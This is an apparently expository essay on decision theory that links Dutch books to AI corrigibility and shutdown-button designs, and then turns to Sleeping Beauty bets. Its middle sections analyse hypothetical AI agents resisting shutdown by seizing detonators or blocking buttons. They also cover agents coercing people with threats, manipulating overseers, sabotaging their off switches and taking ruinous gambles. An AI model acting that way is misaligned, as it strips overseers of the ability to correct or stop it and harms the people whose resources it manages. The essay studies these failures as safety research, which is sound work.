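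Armstrong's remedy is to choose the constant so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the event happens. This requires access to the agent's own probabilities, and the two expectations must still match after anything the agent might learn beforehand. In his example, someone the agent dislikes bets on a coin toss. If that person is equally likely to choose either side, heads and tails may look equally good to the agent in advance. But once that person has bet on heads, the agent would rather see tails. The designers therefore need a different constant for each way things might develop before the toss. For this reason, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010), which concerns an AI that humans might need to destroy, uses a more complicated method than simply making some utilities constant.

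### Does evidence separate them?

Armstrong has also suggested that we can distinguish a false belief from an altered utility function by seeing how the agent responds to evidence. An agent that starts with credence 2/3 in heads may learn from studying the coin that the chance is 1/2, but if it instead values money twice as much when the coin lands heads, no amount of evidence will change its behaviour.

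For example, suppose an agent has credence 1/3 that a coin has two heads and 2/3 that it is fair. Its credence in heads on the next toss is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so it will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Once it sees the coin land tails, it knows that the coin is fair and will pay no more than 50 cents. A second agent knows from the start that the coin is fair, but gives double weight to its winnings and losses on tosses that land heads. It will still pay 67 cents after a thousand tosses, so a bookie can keep selling it tickets at 60 cents indefinitely.

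A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* doubted that the two methods differ, and repeatedly asked Armstrong for a case where they would lead to different behaviour. Armstrong replied that changing one probability requires adjusting many related ones to keep them consistent, whereas changing a utility does not. He then allowed that changing a prior might be equivalent. The commenter answered that the usual way to make X more probable is to double the probability of every world in which X happens and then rescale, which also keeps everything consistent.

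This does answer the argument from learning. If we apply the commenter's method to the hundredth toss of a fair coin, the agent believes that the first 99 tosses are fair and independent, but has credence 2/3 that the hundredth will land heads. The earlier results give it no reason to change that credence. Evidence corrected the other agent's error because that error was about how the coin worked. So when the agent can't affect the event, evidence can distinguish altered utilities from some false beliefs but not all.

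The substitution is also easy to get wrong. A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes a founder whose company has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion. She finds it more comforting to believe that it has a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion, which has the same expected value. Then she receives evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. The true probability rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, so the expected value nearly doubles. Her probability rises only from 90 to about 95 per cent, but it would have to be about 164 per cent to give the same expected value.

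She went wrong by preserving the product of the probability and the prize. Under Armstrong's rule, she would multiply the odds on success by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, and divide all her utilities by nine in worlds where the company would succeed. The evidence would then raise her odds to 2:1 and the true odds to 2:9. Hers would still be nine times the true odds, so she would still make the right decisions.

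### Living with an impossible belief

If an agent has credence 0 in an event and then becomes certain that it happened, conditionalization can't tell it what to believe, because that would require dividing by zero. An agent that is merely indifferent can still update on the event, but then has no preference about what to do next. Real evidence rarely makes anything certain, though, so both agents will usually act on the small remaining chance that the event didn't happen.

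Armstrong imagines an agent that assigns credence 0 to President Kennedy's assassination. If it were in charge of security in Dallas, it would send the bodyguards home. After the shooting, it would decide that the films were fakes and that the body was a double's. But as its attempts to expose the conspiracy failed, it would come to expect each new document to support the official story, because it would think the conspirators had been thorough. If it investigated long enough, it might conclude that there was no conspiracy, and that Oswald had missed and the president's head had burst from natural causes at the same moment. From then on, its expectations about the future would be almost the same as anyone else's.

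A bookie could win a lot from this agent in 1963 but very little later. Settling a bet requires checking something, such as the contents of an archive, and by then the agent would predict those contents correctly. Its credence in the assassination would still be 0, but that credence would rarely affect what the agent did.

An agent that assigns the same utility to every world where the assassination happened would behave much like an agent with credence 0 in the assassination, unless it saw some tiny chance of changing the past. If that utility was low, it might then devote enormous effort to preventing the assassination. The agent with credence 0 wouldn't, because it believes the assassination never happened.

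Armstrong used effective disbelief more deliberately in a thought experiment about two AIs and a noisy wire. Someone sends a 100-digit binary code down the wire to switch on the second AI. The signal almost certainly arrives intact, but there is a tiny chance that random movements of gas molecules will replace it with 100 random digits, which Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. The first AI has the same utility in every world without the miracle, and it can't make the miracle more likely.

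This AI expects the code to arrive, but it cares only about worlds where the digits are random. In those worlds, the right code has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of appearing, so the AI plans as if the second AI will stay off. When the code arrives, the only worlds it still cares about are those where the random digits matched the code by chance. It then acts as if this "false" miracle had occurred and plans sensibly for a world with the second AI switched on.

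The random noise keeps the strange assumption from affecting the AI's views about the past, because if the molecules overwrote the signal by chance, that is not evidence about what happened earlier. The agent that denied the assassination had no such random event separating past from future, so it had to invent fakes and body doubles.

A bookie could make a lot of money from the AI. In return for a cent if the code fails to arrive, the AI would promise him a billion billion dollars if it does, and the code will almost certainly arrive. As in the coin bet, the AI expects this loss to fall almost entirely in worlds it doesn't care about. But after the code arrives, it acts as if it were in one of the rare worlds where it does care, and it owes the money there too. It will therefore behave like an agent that has been ruined and cares about the loss, even though the bet was good by its own values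 when it made it.

The indifferent agent's change of behaviour doesn't expose it to a Dutch book like the one against the barometer agent, because at every stage it acts on its credences given the miracle and updates those credences by conditionalization.

### Can bets reveal what an agent believes?

Economists and philosophers encountered the same problem long before anyone applied it to AI. They call an agent's utility state-dependent if the value of a prize depends on the state of the world, as when a person values an umbrella more in the rain. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory was meant to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, but Savage treated the value of a prize as the same in every state. If the value varies, the derived probabilities may not be the agent's credences.

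Savage called an event "null" if the agent never cares what its choices would bring when that event occurs, and his theory assigns null events probability 0. The agent that is indifferent on heads therefore counts as certain of tails under his theory, and the agent with doubled utilities is assigned a probability of 2/3 for heads. But Savage's axioms exclude the agent that wants less money on heads and more on tails, because they require the same ranking of prizes in every state that isn't null.

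Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with exchange rates in 1990. In a simple version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between receiving $1 only in the first case and receiving $1 only in the second. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable to the agent in both cases, its credence in each is 1/2. But the agent is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If we instead assume that a yen is equally valuable in both, its credence in the first case is 2/3.

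The agent's price for a ticket that pays $1 in the first case is 50 cents, but its price for a ticket that pays 100 yen in the same case is 67 yen. A bookie can't exploit the difference, because a single set of preferences produces both prices. So an agent can appear to have two credences in the same proposition and still be safe from a Dutch book.

According to Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Ramsey recognised this obstacle and put it aside, and most specialists now reject Savage's way around it as ad hoc. Mongin also shows that indifference can protect an agent. His example is a climber who can't distinguish between mountains of similar height. The climber is indifferent between Mont Blanc and Monte Rosa, and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. In 2010, Johan Gustafsson had proposed a money pump against such preferences, using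 three bets that give the climbs in a different order across three possible states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| Bet 2 | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
| Bet 3 | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

Bet 2 beats bet 1 because it is better in state 3 and no worse in the others. Bet 3 beats bet 2 in the same way, and bet 1 beats bet 3, so the climber will pay for a series of trades that returns him to the bet he started with. But suppose the states are his possible levels of fitness next year. If he is in excellent shape, all three climbs will bore him, and if he is in poor shape, he will dread them all equally. He therefore cares about the choice only in state 3, where bet 2 still beats bet 1 but the other comparisons are ties, so his strict preferences no longer form a cycle. Giving credence 0 to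 even one of the states would also break the cycle.

One way to separate beliefs from values is to ask about imaginary situations. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) combines an agent's actual preferences with those it would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. If we ask our two 67-cent bettors what they would pay if heads had a probability of exactly 1/2, the one with the false belief will say 50 cents and the one with doubled utilities will still say 67. But these answers only describe hypothetical choices, so an agent could misreport them without penalty. Baccelli (2017) argues that a full solution requires preferences that go beyond actual choices.

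Another way is to let the agent influence the event, as with the offer to swap the coin. Economists have generally thought that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has such influence, though this is now disputed.

A theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s leaves even more room for trading probability against utility. In their theory, agents rank propositions by how much they would like them to be true, instead of ranking bets with freely chosen prizes. *Probability is real and value is complex* illustrates this with a traveller who must go left or right. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right to bandits. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left to a swamp. Suppose all four combinations are equally probable, and we multiply each probability by 1 minus half the outcome's value, then adjust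 the values so that probability times value stays the same:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right, bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |

The expected value of going left has risen from 0.25 to about 0.29, and that of going right from −0.25 to about −0.22. The traveller still goes left, and every other comparison between these propositions also comes out the same. But going left is now evidence against being in the world with the golden city, even though the choice of path has no effect on which world the traveller is in.

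Some commenters on the post regard this as a mathematical trick. One prefers the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from consistency requirements on beliefs before introducing utility. On that approach, an agent's credences should fit its evidence, and the strange correlation between paths and worlds would count against the second set of numbers. A bookie who sees only the traveller's choices doesn't have that reason to prefer the first set.

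## How can an agent indifferent to its own shutdown be drawn into ruinous bets?

An agent that doesn't care about money after it is shut down will agree to hand over everything it owns if that happens. Designers may still want such an agent, because one that cares about what it would lose by shutting down has a reason to prevent shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves this for an agent that maximises a single running total of reward. Shutdown ends the rewards, so the agent refuses to shut down whenever it expects continuing to have positive value.

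In 2010, Armstrong proposed utility indifference using a scenario in which someone is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI that planned to turn against people would first seize the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. But if the AI were indifferent to being blown up, those steps would only complicate its plan and make it more likely to fail. It would probably skip them, and the person could still set off the explosives. The designers wouldn't need to understand the AI's values for this to work, as long as they could edit its utility function.

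His method uses a random event with two results, one of which will almost certainly set off the explosives. In every world with the triggering result, he subtracts the utility the AI expects given that result and adds the utility it expects given the harmless one, so the AI expects the same utility from both. He recommends using a quantum measurement as the event because the probability of each result stays fixed. A quantum measurement also reduces the risk that the AI will learn in advance that the harmless result is impossible, which would make the correction require dividing zero by zero.

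### The correction term

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) replaced the random event with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The programmers write one utility function, u, as a first attempt at stating their goals, and another, v, to reward a safe shutdown.

The obvious design gives the agent u if nobody presses the button and v if somebody does. But if shutting down earns too little, the agent will pay to keep people away from the button. If it earns too much, the agent will pay to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful so that the programmers want it off. They therefore add a correction to v. In their model, the agent takes an action, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. The correction for each first action is

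(expected u given no press) − (expected v given a press)

The second action can't change this number, so after a press the agent simply maximises v and shuts down. Before that, the expected utility of a first action is

P(no press) × (expected u given no press) + P(press) × (expected v given a press + correction)

The two v terms cancel, so the second bracket also equals the expected u given no press. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, the whole expression reduces to the expected u given no press. The agent will not pay a cent just to make a press more or less likely. It chooses its first action exactly as if it were maximising u and certain that nobody would press the button.

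This resembles the effective disbelief that Armstrong and O'Rourke described, but their result concerned events that the agent can't influence. Here the agent can influence whether the button is pressed, and it can make a press depend on something else, such as the result of a lottery.

### A million dollars for a ten-cent ticket

Suppose the agent controls $1 million, u counts dollars, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button this week. A bookie offers to pay the agent one cent if they don't press it, but the agent must pay the bookie the whole $1 million if they do. The agent accepts because it considers only the case where the button isn't pressed, in which it gains a cent. Under standard credences, its expected loss is about $200,000.

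The agent can lose more by taking control of the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin is worth 10 units of utility to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Given that the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so this plan has an expected utility of 10. The agent would therefore give up almost 5 units to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues compare this with "managing the news", David Lewis's complaint about evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them.

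Benja Fallenstein described a costlier version in 2014. A lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million, so it is worth ten cents on average. The agent considers paying $999,999 for the ticket and building a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The results are:

| | Ticket wins | Ticket loses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the device press the button? | No | Yes |
| Money left | $1,000,001 | $1 |
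| Agent's utility, with the correction | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 |

If the agent does nothing, it keeps its $1 million and has a utility of 1,000,000, so it prefers the ticket. Its expected loss is $999,998.90. Without the device, it would have paid no more than ten cents for the ticket. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels, because the agent acts as if it could make an unlikely event happen by pressing the button whenever the event fails to occur.

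The agent doesn't have to build anything if its overseers already respond to bad results. Suppose they shut it down after any large loss, and it can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $1,000. The agent counts only the outcomes in which it isn't shut down, and in those the gamble has paid off, so it values the gamble at $100. The true expected loss is $450. The overseers' policy is sensible, but it makes the agent ignore the risks they are watching for.

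Soares and colleagues also consider overseers who tend to press the button after what the agent regards as very good news, which gives the agent a reason to change their habits. If the agent has no access to the button, it may commit to behaving destructively after any disappointment so that somebody presses it.

### Selling the off switch

The correction also makes the agent careless about whether a shutdown will work. In another example from the 2015 paper, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The programmers want the machines to stop safely when someone presses the button, and v includes a heavy penalty if they don't. Suppose a supplier offers a one-cent discount on machines that ignore the button. The agent takes the discount because the correction makes up for any resulting loss in expected v. A larger penalty wouldn't change the agent's choice, since the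 correction would grow to match it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a similar weakness in a cruder design, where the reward for shutting down equals the reward the AI would expect once it had reached the point where someone can press the shutdown button. The AI lets itself be shut down if avoiding that point would slightly reduce its reward. But if it finds a slightly profitable use for the button's parts, it has a reason to take the button apart. A bookie could create that reason by offering to buy the parts.

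### A bet on a broken wire

According to Soares and colleagues, an agent with Armstrong's own version of indifference doesn't neglect the shutdown machinery in this way, but it still takes bad gambles. In this version, pressing the button sends a signal, which a random event very occasionally blocks. The agent switches from u to v only if someone presses the button and the signal arrives.

The correction now makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the signal gets through. If the signal gets through, the agent receives v, minus the v it expected in that case, plus the u it would expect if someone pressed the button and the signal failed. After a press, its expected utility therefore equals its expected u in the rare case that the signal fails.

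For example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a press and the signal fails once in a thousand times. The agent behaves as if it had the probabilities in the last column:

| | True probability | Probability the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Press, and the signal gets through | 0.1998 | 0 |
| Press, but the signal fails | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

This agent moves all the probability of a successful shutdown to the case where the button is pressed but the signal fails. It still assigns a press its true probability, so it would refuse to risk $1 million to win a cent by betting that the button won't be pressed. Suppose a lottery device presses the button whenever a ticket loses. The agent will pay only ten cents for a ticket, because when it weighs a loss it considers only the case where the signal fails, and there it has lost its money and still wants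 it.

This protection depends on the agent being unable to influence the signal. If it can, it will press the button itself and arrange for the signal to get through unless the ticket wins, which recreates the improbability drive. When the failure is independent of everything else, Fallenstein couldn't see a way to build the drive, though she hadn't proved it impossible. But she found another bet.

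Suppose the signal has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of failing. The agent has $1 million and finds a businessperson with $10 million. It promises to press its own shutdown button and proposes a bet in which the agent hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through, and the businessperson does the same if the signal fails. The businessperson agrees, being almost certain to win. The agent is also keen, because once it has decided to press the button, it acts as if the signal were certain to fail. It presses the button, the signal gets through, and the agent loses all its money.

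The bet also gives the agent a reason to shut itself down, which the design was supposed to prevent. If the button isn't pressed, the agent uses the true probability of a failure and would never take the bet, but if the button is pressed, it values the bet at $10 million. The agent would have accepted one dollar, whereas a fair bet would require the businessperson to stake about 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as the agent. Nobody has that much money, so competition between businesspeople couldn't produce a fair price.

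### Who bears the loss?

Neither the lottery ticket nor the businessperson's bet is a Dutch book, because the ticket might win and the signal might fail. For any single plan that leaves some chance of no press, the first agent acts on the true probabilities given no press, and these obey the axioms. A bookie can bring the chance of a loss as close to 1 as he likes, but he therefore can't make it certain. The probabilities in the wire version also obey the axioms for each plan.

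The agent acts as if its ticket had one chance in ten million of winning without the device and were certain to win with it. The axioms of probability don't prohibit this jump between plans, because they govern only the credences that go with a single plan. The jump will seem absurd to someone who thinks a device that acts only after the draw can't affect which ticket wins, but that objection relies on a view about cause and effect.

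Like the agent that was indifferent on heads, this agent knows the true odds and loses nothing according to its own utility function. After the businessperson has taken its money, the correction gives it the same utility as having $11 million, so this isn't exploitation in Bales's sense.

The loss falls on the people whose money the agent was managing. They wrote u because they wanted the money, and they still want it after a shutdown. They are like a firm that has agreed to pay its trader, if it dismisses him, the average bonus he would have earned in the cases where it kept him. He earns the most by taking wild gambles and making sure the firm dismisses him whenever they fail. He may understand the odds perfectly, so teaching him more about them won't help the firm.

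However, this defence works only if the agent calculates the correction consistently over time. Arbital's article on utility indifference explains that an agent that recalculates the correction as it goes along may disapprove of the corrections its later self will use. The bookie in Lewis's two-stage book exploited this kind of conflict between an agent's present and future standards, so this version of the agent might be open to a guaranteed loss, which is worse than a bad gamble. If the designers build the future corrections into the utility function from the start, the conflict disappears, but the agent goes back to neglecting its off switch.

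### Breaking the link between the button and the ticket

The improbability drive works because the agent evaluates u only in cases where nobody presses the button, and it can choose which cases those are. One proposal is to evaluate both functions with fixed weights, such as 0.75 for u given no press and 0.25 for v given a press. The Arbital article explains that this doesn't stop the agent from using the button to avoid bad news. If an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, the agent will plan to press the button if and only if it hits. It then acts as if the plan had cut the chance of a hit to 25 per cent. Likewise, it would treat the lottery ticket as having a 75 per cent chance of winning. If v doesn't depend on money, the agent would still pay almost $1 million for the ticket, since the price matters to it only if it wins.

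Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the weights to match the true probability of a press. But there may be no plan that meets this requirement. Suppose the agent first assumes a 10 per cent chance of a press. Its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance of a press 99 per cent. If it then assumes 99 per cent, its best plan is to press the button if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1 per cent. If it then assumes 1 per cent, it returns to the first plan, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

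Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could reason about causes instead. It would calculate the u it would expect if something outside its control kept the button from being pressed, whatever else happened. Olah and Taylor's full proposal takes this form. Blocking the button wouldn't turn a losing ticket into a winning one, so the agent would pay only ten cents for the ticket. But the agent still plans for a world where nobody presses the button, so it would still risk $1 million to win a cent by betting that nobody will.

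The agent would also prepare for the wrong situations. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* attributes this to the agent ignoring most of the real probability, which gives it odd expectations about how the button relates to people's intentions. It might plan for people who want to shut it down, find that the button won't move, and use bombs instead. One could tell people not to use bombs in that situation, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic.

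### Events the agent can't rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways to replace an event that the agent can influence with one that it can't. The first, a "policy counterfactual", bases the agent's reward on whether the event would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. In their concert example, the robot's reward for serving a drink depends on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't affect that, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

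For a shutdown button, the agent's behavior would depend on whether someone would have pressed the button if the agent had, say, done nothing. Building an arm or buying a ticket can't change that, but actually pressing the button can't either. If the agent does something alarming that it wouldn't have done under the default policy, and the programmers press the button in response, the design gives it no reason to shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say this method is unsuitable when people want to control the agent in the actual world.

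The second method, the "causal counterfactual", keeps people in control. It uses stand-in events that the agent can't influence but that guarantee the relevant outcome. In the concert example, one stand-in is that a human has checked the customer and found valid identification. The robot plans for the cases in which a human makes the decision. If a button press becomes certain whatever the agent does, an agent using this method will pursue its shutdown goal.

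This blocks the improbability drive, since the agent can't make the stand-in event depend on a lottery. It may not block ordinary bets. The method requires the stand-in event to be statistically independent of its associated reward, and if that reward depends on money, an offer to bet money on the event breaks this condition. Even if the agent can't rig the event, an agent that wants money only when the event doesn't happen will still accept bets like the earlier one, in which the agent gave up $99 on heads for $1 on tails.

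Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that corrections like those in *Corrigibility* are unstable. Deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent gains a little by keeping the correction and by doing well at the new goal. That would also give it some reason to preserve its off switch, although a bookie could outbid such a small incentive.

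### Planning as if the button did nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, changes the world that the agent plans for rather than its reward function. The agent learns a model of the real world, then makes a copy in which pressing the stop button doesn't stop the agent. It works out the best action in this "planning world" and takes the same action in the real one. If someone presses the real button, a separate part of the program stops the agent. The agent has no direct reason to guard the button, because in the planning world it would keep running even if the button were pressed.

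This agent handles the earlier bets well. In the planning world, pressing the button doesn't refund the price of a losing ticket, so the agent pays at most ten cents for the ticket, with or without a device. The button is also as likely to be pressed there as in reality, so the agent refuses to accept a cent for a bet that loses it $1 million if someone presses the button.

However, the agent will misjudge bets on its own future work. Suppose it is building a factory and will certainly finish unless someone shuts it down, and there is a 20 per cent chance of that. A ticket that pays $1 if the factory opens is worth 80 cents. In the planning world, the factory opens even if someone presses the button, so the agent will pay 95 cents for the ticket, with an expected loss of 15 cents. It might spend its whole $1 million on such tickets and have a 20 per cent chance of losing it all. This is still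 milder than the lottery, because the agent overestimates its chance of finishing by at most the real chance of a shutdown.

Some simpler learning systems make the same mistake without being designed to. A Q-learning agent values each situation by the best one it can reach next, and assumes it will always be free to take the best action. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau showed in 2016 that interruptions therefore don't teach it to avoid being interrupted. According to the Arbital article, this probably won't carry over to more general systems, because it depends on the agent being unable to conceive of an interruption.

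Holtman also warns that an agent may have indirect reasons to control the button. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening to kill people unless they help make paperclips. If the threat would work better with the button out of reach, the agent may block access to it first, even though a press wouldn't stop the agent in the planning world. Another safeguard in his design might help, because it stops the agent when the total reward it expects in the planning world rises above a set limit, and a promising plan for coercion could trigger it. He does not claim that any of these measures removes all the risk, and he recommends using several independent safeguards.

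### Restricting the bets

A simpler precaution is to give the agent little money and forbid it to gamble. A spending limit caps the loss, whatever the agent's utility function. A ban on gambling is harder to enforce, because gambles can be hard to recognize. The agent overvalues any decision whose bad results tend to lead to a shutdown, and most of these decisions aren't explicit bets. For example, it may take an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $1,000 when it chooses a supplier or skips a safety inspection.

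Soares and colleagues object to a similar patch, which would penalise an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the button. The agent would still have its original incentive, so it would look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare the patch to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The same objection applies to a list of prohibited bets, but not to a limit on how much the agent can spend.

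### Agents that care about being switched off

An agent that shared its programmers' concerns, instead of being indifferent, would take their losses into account. In the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent is unsure what its overseer wants and treats the overseer's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad. It therefore has a positive reason to keep the switch working. It would also turn down the million-dollar ticket if it knew its overseer wanted the money, because the overseer would still be poorer after a shutdown.

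*The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out the conditions for this result. The agent must be suitably uncertain about its goal, and the human's decisions must be rational enough to be informative. The agent must also have no other source of the same information, or it might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide. Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about goals isn't enough. An agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants would work better. It would want to find out, but it would still resist being turned off while it drugged people. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that an agent that learns its goals from people may manipulate them into removing restrictions on it.

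Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful about agents that care what people want. A request to shut down suggests that carrying on may be catastrophic, so many such agents would comply without being indifferent to shutdown. He argues that those who still expect agents to resist need to show why the agents would be so confused about human preferences, or so unconcerned with them. If he is right, designers may be sacrificing a lot of performance to solve a problem that is less severe than they think.

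Other recent designs drop the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks for agents that always have a better option than blocking or causing a shutdown. Thorstad criticises designs built on preferential gaps because their agents ignore their own influence on how long they run. *The Veto Variable* still cites the 2015 paper as evidence that nobody knows how to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction.

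## Can an agent that does not know what day it is be exploited?

Philosophers disagree about which credences are the standard ones in the Sleeping Beauty problem, whereas this was usually clear in the bets so far. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday; if it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, and nothing in the room shows what day it is. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

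"Halfers" answer 1/2. Beauty had credence 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no reason to change it. David Lewis defended this answer in 2001. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Adam Elga, whose 2000 paper started the debate among philosophers, also gave an argument for 1/3 that doesn't rely on repetition. Beauty can't tell the two tails wakings apart, so she should give them equal credence. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they don't need the result until Tuesday. If they told Beauty before the toss that it was Monday, she should have credence 1/2 that the coin would land heads. So a Monday waking with heads is as likely as a Monday waking with tails, and each of the three possible wakings gets credence 1/3.

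### Bets against halfers and thirders

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, argued for 1/3 with a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, the bookie offers Beauty an even bet of $15 on tails. At each waking, he offers her an even bet of $10 on heads. A halfer considers both bets fair, and a tiny premium would make her want them. Her results are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
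| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | no waking | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The halfer can be exploited even though her credence in heads never changes, because she makes the waking bet twice if the coin lands tails and only once if it lands heads. A policy of accepting that bet has an expected loss, as calculated on Sunday, of ½ × $20 − ½ × $10 = $5. Sunday's bet then spreads the loss over both outcomes, as the barometer ticket did in Lewis's book.

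Hitchcock also discusses a book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on heads at even odds. On Monday, she accepts a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 1/3. If the bookie doesn't repeat the second bet on Tuesday, she loses $5 however the coin lands. If he repeats it after tails, she wins $20 on the two waking bets and ends up $5 ahead. To avoid this, the bookie has to know what day it is, and Beauty doesn't know that.

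If Beauty knew that the bookie made this offer only on Mondays, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday. Her credence in heads would return to 1/2, and she would refuse the bet because it would then have an expected loss of $5. The book against halfers works even if Beauty knows the bookie's whole strategy. Hitchcock's bookie can go to sleep when Beauty does, take the same drug and offer the same bet whenever they wake, and she will still consider each bet fair.

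Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, doubted Hitchcock's Dutch book and constructed another for the same conclusion. Theirs relies on Lewis's version of the halfer view, which requires Beauty to raise her credence in heads to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday. Suppose that on Sunday she bets $15 on tails at even odds. On Monday, the researchers tell her what day it is, and the bookie offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 2/3. If she takes both bets, she again loses $5 however the coin lands. "Double halfers", who keep their credence at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, would refuse the second bet.

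### What one choice indicates about another

Hitchcock's Dutch book relies on a halfer accepting an even bet on heads when she wakes. In 2002, Frank Arntzenius pointed out that whether she accepts depends on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist judges an action by what it would cause, while an evidential decision theorist also considers what the action would indicate about things she can't influence.

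Suppose an agent and her twin, who always decides as she does, are in separate rooms. Each can take $1 or have $2 sent to the other. A causal decision theorist takes the $1, because this makes her a dollar richer whatever her twin does. An evidential decision theorist sends the $2, because doing so is evidence that her twin will send $2 to her.

If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes twice with the same information and preferences, so she can expect to make the same choice both times. An evidential decision theorist therefore counts a $20 loss on tails if she accepts the bet, $10 for each waking. With credence 1/2 in heads, she values the waking bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 and refuses it. A causal decision theorist with the same credence counts only the $10 she stakes now, since this choice has no effect on the other one, and considers the bet fair.

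The same reasoning gives the highest price that each kind of agent would pay for a $1 ticket on heads, if the bookie offers one at every waking:

| | Credence 1/2 in heads | Credence 1/3 in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| Evidential decision theorist | 33 cents | 20 cents |

Over many repetitions, Beauty breaks even at a price of 33 cents, since she gains 67 cents after heads and loses 33 cents twice after tails. An outsider who stays awake throughout and has credence 1/2 in heads would price the tickets the same way, so the price alone doesn't show Beauty's credence.

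Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in cases like Sleeping Beauty. The causal thirder gives tails twice the credence of heads, and the evidential halfer counts the stakes on tails twice. An evidential thirder does both, and Briggs gave a Dutch book against her. On Sunday, she bets $15 on heads at even odds. At each waking, she accepts a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She values this bet at ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = 0, because she expects to win the $5 twice if the coin landed tails. She loses $5 overall either way, since on heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $10.

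A causal halfer can also deny that losing to Hitchcock's bookie makes her irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends her by comparing the waking bets to a game played with a clone, in which each player either takes $1 or sends the other $2. Two causal decision theorists who each take the $1 end up poorer than two people who send the $2, but they don't regard this as a mistake, because each did the best she could given what the other was going to do. But unlike the two players, Beauty has only one bank account, and she loses $5 from it whichever way the coin lands.

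### A book against evidential decision theorists

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) drops this assumption. The researchers now wake Beauty on both days, and two coins determine the colour of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second lands either "grey", which makes Tuesday's room grey, or "opposite", which makes it black if Monday's was white and white if Monday's was black.

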